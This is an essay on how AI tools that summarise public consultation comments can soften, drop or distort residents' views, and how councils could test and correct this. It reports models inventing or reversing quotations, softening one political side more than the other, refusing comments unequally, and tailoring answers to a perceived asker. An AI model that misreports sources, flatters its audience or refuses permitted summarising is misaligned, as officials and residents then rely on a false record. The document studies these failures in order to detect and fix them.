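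The audit is the best guide to whether a summary weakens an individual text, because it compares each summary with its own source on the same scale. The tweet experiment is closer to public input, because one summary has to cover many people's opinions, but its models are obsolete. *Fair or Framed?* tested newer models, asking seven of them to write a total of 10,850 news articles from sets of opinion statements on 31 topics. The articles leaned left even when the opinions were balanced. When the side a model leaned towards was in the minority, the model gave it extra weight, and otherwise it followed the majority. If consultation tools did the same, their summaries would over-represent left-leaning minorities but not right-leaning ones.

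The quotations in these articles were worse, with 33% to 38% of them changing a supporter's statement to express the opposite view, although the instructions had forbidden distortion. Writing a news story gives a model more freedom than summarising does, and a story needs speakers on both sides, which may lead a model to invent an opponent. But consultation reports also contain quotations, which staff can check by searching the original comments for the exact words.

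### Harsh comments from the left and from minorities

Most of this research treats softening as a possible problem for conservatives, and very little evidence covers harsh comments from the left. The browser audit's 15 far-left articles are too few to analyse. Criticism of Republicans survived better than any other kind of slant, but most of that criticism was journalism. A resident who writes "Landlords are parasites" or "Every officer in that station is a thug" is making a sweeping attack on a group, much like someone who calls immigrants parasites. Under the halving rule, all three comments would be softened equally if they were equally harsh.

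A model might soften left- and right-leaning views differently because of the groups they attack. Khorramrouz and Levy found that models refused abusive requests about Muslims more often than similar ones about Christians. If softening follows the same pattern, "Christians are bigots" would keep more of its force in a summary than "Muslims are bigots". This unequal treatment would depend on the target and not directly on the writer's politics. A conservative Christian and a secular feminist who both attack Islam would have their views softened equally, although a study might count the first as right-leaning and the second as left-leaning.

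Minority residents can also lose out because their own experiences may involve language that models have learned to avoid. Models often refused the interviews with survivors of firearm violence that Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues studied, and a model that accepted such testimony might still tone it down. The halving rule weakens a minority's accounts of hostility as well as hostile comments about that minority. If a transgender resident describes an assault in a comment with an intensity of 9, the rule reduces the intensity to 6.5, while a neighbour's polite objection to a gender-neutral toilet barely changes.

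Kim and colleagues changed the name on a comment but kept the wording the same, so their experiment couldn't show what happens when people write in a dialect, quote abuse they have received or use a slur about themselves. The studies of political balance can't show this either, because they rely almost entirely on news articles and on tweets labelled left or right.

The labels "left" and "right" also fit some residents badly. A Muslim mother might write angrily that a school's lessons on gender insult her faith, and add that the head teacher called her a bigot for saying so. Her letter is conservative on gender, but it also complains about how a public institution treated a member of a religious minority. A summary could soften her objection to the lessons and keep her complaint about the head teacher, or do the reverse, and a single left-to-right score would not show which one it had softened.

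## When softening is justified and when it misreports the public

A council officer might deliberately tone down the Muslim mother's letter out of consideration for the head teacher or for transgender pupils at the school. The officer might also write "concerns about cultural integration" instead of repeating a claim that Islam treats women as property, because Muslims in the town will read the summary on the council's website. If these choices are right, a model that makes them helps the council, even though its summary no longer matches the comments.

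### The case for leaving offensive views out

Abuse hurts the people it is about, and it may hurt more in an official report than in a neighbour's letter. Some may stop taking part in public debate, and the council would then hear less from the people its decision affects most. This effect is plausible, but researchers know little about its size. Rossini, Vaccari and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance*, point out that most research has dealt with speech that is rude but not necessarily harmful, which leaves a significant gap in knowledge about harmful speech and its targets. Gao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *A Crisis of Civility?*, found that online political conversations that start out uncivil tend to become more so. In a deliberation with several rounds, a summary that repeated the insults from one round might make the next one worse, though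 this wouldn't apply to residents who write to a consultation only once.

Officials also need something they can act on. A highways engineer can do something about a blind bend, but not about "you morons".

A more ambitious argument is that some preferences should have no influence on public decisions. Its best-known defenders include people who otherwise want governments to give citizens what they want. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist Harsanyi defended a form of utilitarianism in which the best policy is the one that best satisfies people's preferences. He replaced people's actual preferences with those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully in a suitable state of mind. He excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice even if they survived this correction. In his view, our duties to others rest on goodwill, and goodwill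 towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another. He still counted the malicious person as part of the moral community, but held that their hostile side has "no claim for a hearing" when society works out what is best overall.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude a wider class of preferences. As BLTC Research explains, he distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. Suppose a council has one hall to let. Forty residents want it for a Somali women's group and 30 want it for a chess club. Another 20 wouldn't use the hall themselves but don't want Somalis to have it. If the council counts everyone, the 20 external preferences give the chess players' wishes extra weight, and the chess club wins by 50 to 40. If it counts only what people want for themselves, the women's group wins by 40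 to 30.

Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), argued that counting some of these preferences is also inconsistent. He imagined a Nazi who wants Jews to get less of what they want because they are Jews. A government that tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible justifies this by saying that everyone's preferences matter equally. The Nazi's preference conflicts with that principle, so the government would contradict itself by counting it.

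Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, examined how institutions could exclude such preferences. Rights usually work as what he called output filters, forbidding certain decisions however many people want them. An input filter keeps certain preferences out of the calculation altogether. Goodin thought rights were not enough, because a government that weighs a wish to humiliate people has already shown them disrespect, even if a right then stops it from granting the wish. This argument comes closer than the other two to justifying a softened summary, because it objects to officially recognising the preference as well as to its effect on the decision.

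### Discounting a view requires knowing about it

All three arguments are mainly about how much weight a preference should have in a decision, and they don't settle whether the record of what people said may hide it. An official who wanted to follow Dworkin when renting out the hall would need to know that 20 of the chess club's 50 supporters had no use for the hall. If the summary described their reason as "concerns about community balance", the official would probably think it respectable and give it weight. Softening is therefore worse than omission for anyone who wants to exclude hostile preferences, because the preference still counts but the official can no longer see why it shouldn't.

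Goodin's proposal needs more information than an ordinary count of preferences does. He wanted decision-makers to consider why people want things and what else they want. For example, they could ignore preferences that people wish they didn't have, or that people would give up if everyone else did too. They can't do this from a summary that leaves out people's reasons.

Motives are also hard to separate. Dworkin thought that people who object to pornography on public display usually have a mixture of tastes, ambitions and moral beliefs, and that our vocabulary for motives is too crude to distinguish them. Someone may oppose a hostel because of the parking, the effect on house prices and a dislike of foreigners. If a model keeps the complaint about parking and drops the dislike, the objection looks purely practical, although the resident might not have written without the dislike. Dworkin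 dealt with mixed motives at the point of decision, suggesting that nobody should suffer serious damage from a legal restriction that only preferences with mixed motives could justify.

Harsanyi ended his essay by describing a duty of intellectual honesty, which requires people to accept very unpleasant truths whether or not doing so is useful. He allowed tact in what we tell others, but not in what we admit to ourselves. He was writing about individuals, but if the same distinction holds for a council, it could publish a milder report, while the officials making the decision would need the full one.

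Goodin similarly proposed extending the rules of courtesy in legislatures so that members could not give racist reasons for a law during debates. Members could still vote as their constituents wished, and might even boast about their motives outside the chamber. He admitted that the legislature's refusal to notice these motives would be little more than "a polite fiction", but thought it a valuable gesture towards the people concerned. Everybody in his example may know what the fiction conceals, whereas an official who sees only a softened summary doesn't know what was changed or left out.

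That official will also find it harder to answer the public. Suppose 80 residents write, some of them in foul language, that asylum seekers will get council flats ahead of local families. If this is false, the council could publish its rules for allocating flats. A summary that mentions only "pressure on housing" gives the council no reason to do so. Softening can even harm the people it is meant to protect, because a mosque deciding whether to hire a guard needs to know how hostile its neighbours are.

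Residents can compare the summary with what they wrote. Those who find that their demand has become a "concern" may reasonably conclude that nobody listened, and people who already distrusted the council will have written evidence to support their distrust. Although Dworkin would give the Nazi's preference no weight, he argued in The New York Review of Books in 2006 that a majority can't fairly expect bigots to accept its decisions unless they were free to express their bigotry beforehand. He made a similar argument in Index on Censorship, where he extended this freedom to people's tastes and prejudices as well as their political convictions.

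Waldron, who defends laws against hate speech, replied that with enough safeguards such laws reduce the legitimacy of other laws very little. But he would limit hate speech laws to questions that society has settled, such as race, and leave current controversies open. Consultations are usually about unsettled questions, such as how many asylum seekers a town should house, so even Waldron's view gives little reason to hide what residents think. Both philosophers were discussing bans on speech, and a council that softens a comment hasn't stopped anyone from speaking. But the council asked for the comment, so it has some responsibility to report it correctly.

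Softening also raises the question of who should decide which views count. Goodin was willing to let officials override some preferences because voters can later judge the results and remove those officials. Voters can't judge a choice that a model made without anyone noticing, and they have no vote on who runs the company that trained it.

### Rude words and intolerant claims

Much of this disagreement disappears if a summary removes rude words and keeps the claims. Researchers who study online debate draw a useful distinction here, although their terms conflict. *Democracy online* (Papacharissi, 2004) separates civility from politeness. The Engaging News Project quotes Papacharissi's definition of incivility as behaviour that threatens democracy, denies people their personal freedoms or stereotypes social groups, all of which someone can do politely.

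Rossini, in *Beyond Incivility*, uses "incivility" for rudeness and "intolerance" for most of what Papacharissi had in mind. By her definition, incivility is a feature of a comment, such as a swear word or name-calling, that could be removed without changing the substance. Intolerance is part of the substance, and includes demeaning or silencing people because of their religion, ethnicity or other characteristics, attacking their rights and encouraging violence against them. One of her examples, the opinion that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, contains no rude words.

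The definition of incivility works as a test of which words a summary can leave out. The comments below are invented.

| Comment | Tone | Claim | What the summary should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You useless lot haven't emptied our bins for three weeks." | Rude | Not intolerant | An angry complaint about three weeks of missed collections |
| "With respect, Roma families should not be eligible for the new flats." | Polite | Intolerant | A demand to exclude Roma families, attributed to the resident |
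| "Keep the bloody Roma out of the new flats." | Rude | Intolerant | The same demand, with a note that it was forcefully expressed |

A filter that reacts to rude words would probably block the wrong comments. In public comments on news websites and a news organisation's Facebook page, Rossini found that incivility tended to occur where people gave reasons for their opinions and argued with those who disagreed. Intolerance was more common in discussions about minorities and civil society where most people agreed, and it tended to go unchallenged. *More Than Just Shouting?* (Rossini, 2021) adds that much of the online abuse is aimed at politicians and comes with an opinion backed by reasons. If people write to councils in the same way, dropping rude comments would remove many of the reasons people give, while some of the most intolerant demands would get through because they are polite.

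Software has difficulty distinguishing impolite style from intolerant substance. *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility* (2024) presents 13,000 American political tweets that people labelled separately for each. Even state-of-the-art classifiers had trouble with this task, because it often requires understanding meaning and social context. Newer models may do better, but a council shouldn't assume that its filter can tell a rude complaint from an intolerant one.

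Ridicule doesn't fit the test because, as Dworkin said in his 2006 essay, nobody can repackage its substance in less offensive language without expressing something quite different. Suppose a council asks whether a church should run a new primary school, and a resident replies with a parody of the Lord's Prayer addressed to the planning department. A summary could say that the resident opposes the plan and thinks the council defers to the church. But the parody also treats prayer as absurd, and any polite sentence about it will lose some of the contempt. The model can report the whole opinion only by repeating mockery that believers will find offensive.

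Dworkin defended the right to publish the Danish cartoons of Muhammad, but thought British and American newspapers were right, on balance, not to reprint them. Reprinting could have led to more deaths, and anyone who wanted to judge the cartoons could find them online. Similarly, a council's report could describe the parody as a mock prayer opposing the church's role instead of printing it, as long as the officials making the decision can read the original.

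### What the law requires of the record

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must consider relevant public submissions and explain the basis of its rule. Courts read this as a duty to respond to significant comments. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court described these as comments that raise a relevant point and would require a change to the proposed rule if the agency accepted them. An agency can therefore ignore pure abuse, but it can't ignore a significant point because it came with abuse. "You crooks let the plant dump solvent a mile above our water intake" is rude and may well be significant. If officials read only a summary that mentions "concerns over water quality", they might never answer the allegation, and a court could send the rule back.

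English courts judge public consultations by four principles, which come from a 1985 case about schools in the London borough of Brent and were endorsed by the UK Supreme Court in 2014. A public body must consult while its plans are still open to change, give people enough information, allow them enough time, and conscientiously take their responses into account. It may still reject what most respondents want. Decision-makers can rely on a summary, but a bad one creates a legal risk. In a 2005 case brought by the National Association of Health Stores, the Court of Appeal held that a minister is not presumed to know everything civil servants know. Their briefing must therefore include anything the law requires the minister to consider.

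Neither duty requires an institution to publish slurs. Softening is most likely to cause legal trouble when it removes a claim or a reason, and an American agency can usually meet its duty without reporting how angry people were. In Great Britain, however, the Equality Act 2010 also requires public bodies to consider the need to foster good relations between groups, such as people of different religions. A council will find this harder if it doesn't know that forty residents are hostile to the newcomers' religion.

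### When the institution prefers a quiet record

The institution that summarises public comments is often the one they criticise, so it may not object to a milder summary. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the methods developers use to make models safe can also serve censorship and manipulation. The same method can stop a model from giving instructions for a bomb or from discussing a massacre, depending on who decides what to suppress.

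People can control a model at three points. Filtering its training text has the deepest effect but requires enormous resources. Post-training takes fewer resources, and its effects last, though people can train them away or get around them. System prompts and filters change the model only superficially, but they need little expertise and take effect at once. For a consultation tool, the system prompt matters most. A council could write "keep the tone constructive" in its instructions without intending to censor anyone.

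Their evidence comes mainly from chatbots. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then replace it with a refusal. In the United States, changes to Grok's instructions appear to have moved its answers towards Elon Musk's views. These cases show that the methods work for political purposes, but not that any government has used them to soften a summary of public comments.

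Ball and Hackemann discuss the objection that governments can censor models in other ways, such as banning them. They can, but people notice when a model disappears, whereas readers of a softened summary may suspect nothing. A stronger objection is that any method that makes a model follow instructions can make it follow bad ones as well as good ones. A council needs the same methods to make a model report insults accurately and leave out its own opinions, and a model that ignored instructions would be no safer. Consultation summaries also have an advantage over chatbot answers, because someone can check them against the original comments. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, but they call for developers to disclose more about their methods, at least to independent auditors, for better tests of political bias and information suppression, and for enough competition that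 users can choose another model.

### Removing words and saying so

A council that wants to spare people abuse without misreporting its residents can disclose what it removes. A report on the hotel consultation, with its 600 responses, might include this note:

> Staff removed slurs from 14 responses and withheld three that threatened a named person. Of these 17 people, 13 opposed the plan and four supported it. The totals in this report include all of them, and the summary includes their reasons.

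With such a note, the people targeted by the slurs don't have to read them, and the totals for both sides stay correct. Readers can also see that the council removed more from opponents than from supporters. That alone doesn't prove bias, since opponents may have written more slurs, but a sceptical resident would know what to ask about. Goodin's objection to official recognition of degrading preferences would still apply in part, because the council acknowledges that people hold them. But the council doesn't repeat the language or suggest that those preferences deserve weight in the decision.

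A vague note about what was left out is much less useful than a specific one. According to a standard notice on Regulations.gov, agencies may redact or withhold submissions for reasons that include private information, inappropriate language and duplication of a mass mailing. Without separate numbers for each reason, readers can't tell whether a missing submission was a duplicate or the only statement of an opinion. "Inappropriate language" could also mean anything from one swear word to a page of threats.

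Detailed notes also have risks. A politician who supports the hotel plan could use the 13 abusive opponents to discredit hundreds of polite ones. Counting people as well as comments would help, because a few people may write most of the abuse. In the American data from *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility*, about 20% of users wrote roughly 80% of the uncivil tweets. Staff will also disagree about borderline cases, so the council should publish its rules and let residents appeal if it withholds their comments.

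If staff remove the slurs before the model sees the comments, they can count them and note the contempt that came with them. The model can then summarise the rest, which OpenAI's exception for user-supplied text allows even where the views are hateful. If the model removes the slurs as it writes, there may be nothing to count, because a model that turns a demand into a "concern" leaves no record of the change. The council can find such changes only by comparing the summary with the comments.

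## Testing for softening and correcting it

To check whether the tool it plans to use treats both sides of a consultation alike, an institution can write test comments that differ only in the side they take and run them through the tool. Real comments are less suited to this test because the two sides may also differ in how angrily they write.

### Matched pairs in realistic batches

The two comments in each test pair take opposite sides of one question. An opponent of the hostel might write, "The council has sold us out. Put these people somewhere else, and sack whoever signed this off." The matching comment from a supporter might be, "The people fighting this hostel are a disgrace. Open it tomorrow, and sack any councillor who gives in to them." Both comments contain an accusation, a demand about the hostel and a call for dismissals. They are also similar in length, which matters because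 short responses got slightly lower coverage in the Canadian audit.

People then rate from 0 to 10 how strongly each comment expresses its view. The raters should come from both sides, since a supporter of the hostel may find the attack on the council milder than an opponent does. The testers keep a pair only if its two comments get similar ratings from each group of raters. Some pairs should make the same accusation against different religions. Others should be about missed bin collections, to show how much the model softens anger when the subject is harmless.

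Writing hundreds of comments by hand is slow, so testers may fill in templates such as "I am disgusted by X" or have a model write the comments. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared these methods for requests to chatbots about six contested topics, including immigration. One set of requests came from real users, a second came from templates, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a third, with instructions to match the two sides in intensity. Three people judged which requests a real person was most likely to have typed. They put the real ones first 39.2% of the time, the model's 36.1% and the templated ones 24.7%. Three models doing the same task put the templated requests first only 15.5% of the time, and agreed with each other much more than the people did.

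A model may therefore recognise a templated test more easily than a person would. Chalkidis didn't test whether recognition changes a model's answers, but did find that templates exaggerated the model's leaning in the direction of the words in the slot, even when a request was meant to be neutral.

Model-written comments look like the better choice as long as people still rate them, since the model may soften one side while writing. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* asked four models to describe political topics twice, once with a subtle left-wing slant and once with a subtle right-wing slant. A judge model found clear differences between the two versions in 99.4% of Claude Opus 4.7's pairs, but little or no difference in 55.4% of GPT-5.5's. When asked for a right-wing slant, GPT-5.5 refused or slanted the text to the left 1.9% of the time, mainly on topics involving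 race and identity.

The testers then hide the pairs among ordinary comments. One batch might contain 100 real comments about parking and costs, ten that make the opponents' demand in different words, and ten that make the supporters'. The order should vary from batch to batch. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2024) found that a passage's position, length and use of emotionally arousing words all affected how much models took from it. The proportions should vary too, since the experiment with political tweets found a tilt against the right mainly when the right was in the majority.

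### Scoring the summaries

People who haven't seen the original comments read each summary and answer three questions about each planted view: whether it appears in the summary (survival), which side the summary puts it on (stance), and how strongly the residents seem to hold it, from 0 to 10 (intensity). The last question has to be about the residents because a good summary can calmly report that ten people are furious. Raters should also mark any remark that no resident made.

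Deas and McKeown likewise measure stance and intensity separately. "Praises" and "supports" express the same stance, but "praises" is stronger. Their other three measures are the object of the stance, the reasoning and how far the sources agree, so their list is close to the five things a faithful summary keeps.

For each view, softening is the difference between two ratings:

*softening* = *source intensity* − *summary intensity*.

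A negative result means that the summary made the view stronger. Asymmetry is the difference between the two sides' averages:

*asymmetry* = *average softening of opponents* − *average softening of supporters*.

Suppose the opponents' comments go from 8 to 5 and the supporters' from 8 to 6.5. The table adds invented survival rates.

| | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Source intensity | 8 | 8 |
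| Summary intensity | 5 | 6.5 |
| Softening | 3 | 1.5 |
| Summaries that report the view | 60% | 90% |

The asymmetry is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 points. Because the comments started out equally intense, this is unequal treatment.

The figure of 1.5 covers only the views that survived. If missing views count as an intensity of 0, the opponents' average falls to 0.6 × 5 = 3 and the supporters' to 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85, which raises the asymmetry to 2.85. But a 0 could also mean that the summary reports a view without feeling, so it's clearer to publish survival and softening separately. Reversals also need their own count, because a furious opponent whom the summary turns into a furious supporter still scores 8, which registers as no softening.

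An asymmetry of zero isn't enough either. A tool that reduced every comment to 4 would treat both sides alike and still mislead the council about how residents feel.

The number of batches depends on how small an asymmetry the testers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an asymmetry of *δ* (delta) at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

*n* = (2.8*σ* / *δ*)²

batches, where *σ* (sigma) is the standard deviation of the gap between the two sides from one batch to the next. If *σ* is 2 points, about 14 batches are enough for an asymmetry of 1.5, but an asymmetry of 0.5 takes about 125. With five raters for each view, 125 batches require 1,250 ratings, or around 21 hours of work at a minute each. A large agency could easily afford that, and several small councils that use the same tool could share the cost.

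Asking people to summarise the same batches within the same word limit would show how much of the softening comes from compression. But the test can't show which stage of training caused the rest.

### Judges, word lists and imagined readers

A model could rate the summaries more cheaply, but it may have the same bias as the tool. If both have learned that "raised concerns" is a normal way to describe opposition to immigration, the judge won't detect the omission. In the study of consistency training, four models judged the same answers for how evenly they treated left- and right-wing topics. GPT-5.5's answers came third among six large models when GPT-5.5 was the judge and last when Gemini 3.1 Pro was. Claude Opus 4.7 came first when it judged itself, and first or second with the other judges. Using several judges from different developers gives some protection, but similar training may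 have given them all the same bias.

Older automatic measures are also unreliable. Deas and McKeown asked political science students to rate summaries and compared their ratings with automatic scores for stance, object and intensity. The correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.09, so the scores barely predicted the students' ratings. Of the general measures of summary quality, two usually favoured left-leaning summaries and two usually favoured right-leaning ones. A fifth, which only counts shared words, showed few such differences, and Deas and McKeown suspect that the models inside the other four are politically biased.

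Existing software can score toxicity, but the scores mix up tone and content. If a summary turns "Keep the bloody Roma out of the new flats" into an attributed demand to exclude Roma families, the score may fall sharply even though the claim is intact. The score may hardly change when a summary drops the claim by reducing a polite request to exclude them to "views on housing allocation". Word lists have a similar weakness. The intensity score that Deas and McKeown tested averages the emotional charge of certain words, and its correlation with the students' ratings was 0.09 for left-leaning summaries and −0.02 for right-leaning ones.

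Models also adapt their answers to who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 answers to political questions from six models, changing only how the asker introduced themselves. With no introduction, the models' answers to the 500 survey questions that most divide the American parties were closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%. On a finer measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

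Part of that difference is a ceiling effect, since a model that already gives the Democratic answer to three quarters of the questions can't move much further in that direction. The models also seemed to default to a particular kind of reader. When the researchers asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time even with no introduction. When the researchers asked who that person probably was, 94% of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic.

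The effect on summaries could be much smaller, because a summary, unlike a survey answer, has a source text to follow. Testers can easily check by running the same batch several times, telling the tool that the summary is for a council officer, then for a councillor who backs the hostel, then for one who opposes it. If the summaries differ in how strongly they express the residents' views, the tool is adapting to its audience. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying the asker's identity like this and reporting how much the results change. The test should also include the tool's real system prompt, which contains most of the clues about who will read the summary.

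### Instructions, quotations and separate summaries

The easiest remedy is to tell the model what to preserve. A council could ask it to report how strongly residents feel, give the number who hold each view and add no comments of its own. However, the evidence that this works is weak. In the rewriting experiment, models changed the opinions people had expressed, although they were told to keep the user's meaning.

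An instruction can also make a model fairer by making its answers vaguer. The researchers who developed consistency training gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website. The model's score for treating the two sides alike rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its score for answering helpfully fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, because many full answers became partial ones. A summariser that reacted the same way would show less asymmetry but more softening, so a council should measure asymmetry and softening before and after it changes the instructions.

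Quotations are harder to soften. The tool can attach two or three to every claim, each with a link to the full comment, and ordinary software can check the wording against the originals. This would catch altered quotations like those in the model-written news stories. Deas and McKeown's results show that quotations can back up a summary but not replace it. They picked the source sentence closest to a human-written summary and scored it from 0 to 100 for consistency with the sources. These copied sentences scored 97, while the best models' own sentences scored 42 for the left and 54 for the right. But a copied sentence is almost bound to score well on such a measure, and it shared only about half as many words with the human summary as the models' sentences did.

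Even authentic quotations can give a false overall impression, for example if a tool quotes the rudest opponent and the most thoughtful supporter. Choosing at random among the comments that make a given claim avoids this, though staff may still have to remove names and slurs. The main drawback is the time staff need to read the quotations before publication.

Another option is to summarise each side separately, so that the model doesn't have to reconcile them in one paragraph. Deas and McKeown collected 907 American controversies from The Flip Side, a newsletter that publishes short summaries of left-wing and right-wing views. Models received about ten opinion passages from both sides, in alternating order, and wrote one sentence for each side. The students gave GPT-4o's sentences 3.2 for intensity and the newsletter's 2.9, with the same scores for stance. This is encouraging, particularly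 for a model from 2024. But GPT-4o's sentences were about twice as long, which left more room for force and detail. Deas and McKeown also found that all the models had trouble staying faithful to the side they were summarising.

Separate summaries also have drawbacks specific to consultations. The tool has to sort the comments by side first, and any comment it missorts will end up in the wrong summary. Sorting also makes a refusal more likely to remove a whole side. Many residents don't belong to a side, such as someone who supports the hostel but wants it half the size. Their comments need a third summary, and every summary needs to state how many people it covers, or a side with 20 people will look as large as one with 500.

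### Human checks and other models

For the narrower problem of refused and blocked comments, the software can log each one for staff to read and add to the totals. At PNNL's estimate of five minutes per comment, a consultation with 10,000 comments and a refusal rate of 2% would need about 17 hours of reading. At 20% it would need about 167 hours, and trying another model first would make more sense.

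A log contains no softened comments, because the model accepted them. To find them, staff can take a random sample of accepted comments and look for each one in the summary. Checking 200 comments also takes about 17 hours, and staff could then estimate the share of softened comments to within about 6 or 7 percentage points. If they record which side each comment took, they can also roughly check whether the model softens one side's comments more than the other's in the real consultation, although the two sides won't be equally angry.

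Residents know best what they meant, so a council could send each of them the sentence that covers their comment and ask whether it says what they meant, as strongly as they meant it. DeliberationBank's ratings show that people can judge how well a summary represents their own opinion, but the raters were paid study participants. Residents who distrust the council may not reply, and the council can't contact anonymous ones. Approval doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since AI-assisted paragraphs misled readers even after the writers had approved them. Still, a low approval rate on one side would be a good reason to reread that side's comments.

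Changing the model can greatly reduce refusals, and the difference between Edge and the other two browsers suggests that it may also reduce asymmetry. But a model's reputation for being unrestricted is a poor guide to its behaviour. In the consistency training study, Grok 4.3 refused 10% of the requests in a benchmark of paired political requests, more than any other model compared, and was also the least even-handed.

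The advantage may not last. On the same study's own measures of consistency and helpfulness, GPT-5 averaged 64.7%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%. An institution that picks the best model should repeat its test whenever the vendor updates the model. A base model isn't a practical alternative, because it may write more comments instead of summarising the ones it was given. Removing a finished model's ability to refuse would leave its preference for mild wording in place, unless the same training mechanism produces both the refusals and the preference.

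### Consistency training

Developers can also train a model to treat the two sides alike. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, from researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, opens with an example of unequal treatment. When asked to attack Islam, GPT-5.5 refused to make a "blanket attack" and offered a more limited critique, but it answered the same request about Christianity with a list of ten kinds of harm. Each answer might be defensible alone, so a reader can see the bias only by comparing them.

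The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small Chinese open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Half were questions about how good or bad a position, policy or person is, and the model earned rewards for answering properly. The other half were requests to "Tell me about" a controversial topic. For these, a judge model compared each answer with one left-slanted and one right-slanted example, and gave the highest score for balance to an answer halfway between them. It scored substance separately, and the reward was the product of the two scores.

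| Answer | Balance | Substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly one-sided and substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly one-sided and substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Unhelpful | Any | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores stops the model from achieving balance by being vague, as Claude did when given the instructions. On a separate Anthropic benchmark, which checks whether a model helps both sides of a dispute equally, even-handedness rose from 82% to 98% and refusals fell from 4% to 0%. On the researchers' own test, the score for treating the two sides alike rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and the helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%.

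Neither the training nor the researchers' own test covers summaries. The test prompts are requests to describe, argue or give evidence that something is good or bad, and none contains a text to summarise. The Anthropic benchmark measures whether the model helps both sides equally, not whether a summary matches its source. A model could therefore score 98% and still summarise "Stop bringing in people" as "concerns".

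The training might even harm summaries if it gives the model a habit of finding the midpoint between left and right. The midpoint is a reasonable target for a general question about immigration, but if 500 of 600 residents oppose a hostel, a faithful summary is lopsided, and the model might make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. The model might also still add caveats that no resident wrote. On the Anthropic benchmark, it volunteered opposing views in 43% of its answers after training, compared with 39% before.

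Developers could probably adapt the method to summaries by giving the model batches of matched comments and rewarding it for keeping each view at its original intensity, with a penalty for any difference between the sides. The original training was cheap by the standards of AI development because it needed no human labels and changed only a small set of added parameters. A version for summaries would need people to rate at least some of the comments. It would also have to be carried out by someone with access to the model's parameters, which in practice means a developer or a vendor that uses an open model rather than a town council.

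### What US procurement rules require

American federal agencies already have to ask for politically neutral models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply the order. It lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

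The memo requires agencies to request only four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad outputs. A vendor could supply all four for a consultation tool that still softens comments. Users can report softening only if they notice it, which is unlikely.

Agencies may ask for more if they think a particular use calls for it. The optional list includes the kinds of output that filters block, features that let users trace an output to its source, and the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of prompts on political topics. For a consultation tool, the first two would be more useful than most bias tests. But the list doesn't cover whether summaries preserve what people said.

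The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) sets the most specific testing requirement. Its contract clause requires vendors to test for systematic bias towards any viewpoint, using paired prompts where feasible, and to check their compliance every year. They must also give notice before making content moderation changes that could affect neutrality. These rules apply to a model's "default responses", and a vendor could pass by showing that it treats questions about both parties the same way. The clause also exempts management and operating contracts, the type under which Battelle runs PNNL, so it probably doesn't apply to the laboratory's work on CommentNEPA.

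The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has made its AI purchasing rules less specific. Its new contract clause drops most of the language about "unbiased AI principles", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Formal rulemaking is still to come.

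The GSA may also run automated checks for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant. The ambiguity could be harmful for consultation tools, because a faithful summary of a consultation on immigration is full of ideological content, all of it from residents. A check run only on the summary might flag "Forty respondents demanded that the town stop taking in people" and approve "Some residents raised concerns", which would reward softening.

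The principles could cover softening, because a request to summarise public comments is arguably a request for analysis, and a summary that makes opponents sound calmer than they are isn't truthful. But the principles don't include a test that compares the summary with the comments. An agency can add one to its contracts. The Department of Energy lets the government define or approve the tests, and Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon's guidance of 20 October 2026 includes contract language that officials can adapt to each purchase. Either agency could add a sentence requiring tests on matched pairs of public comments, with separate results for survival, softening and asymmetry.
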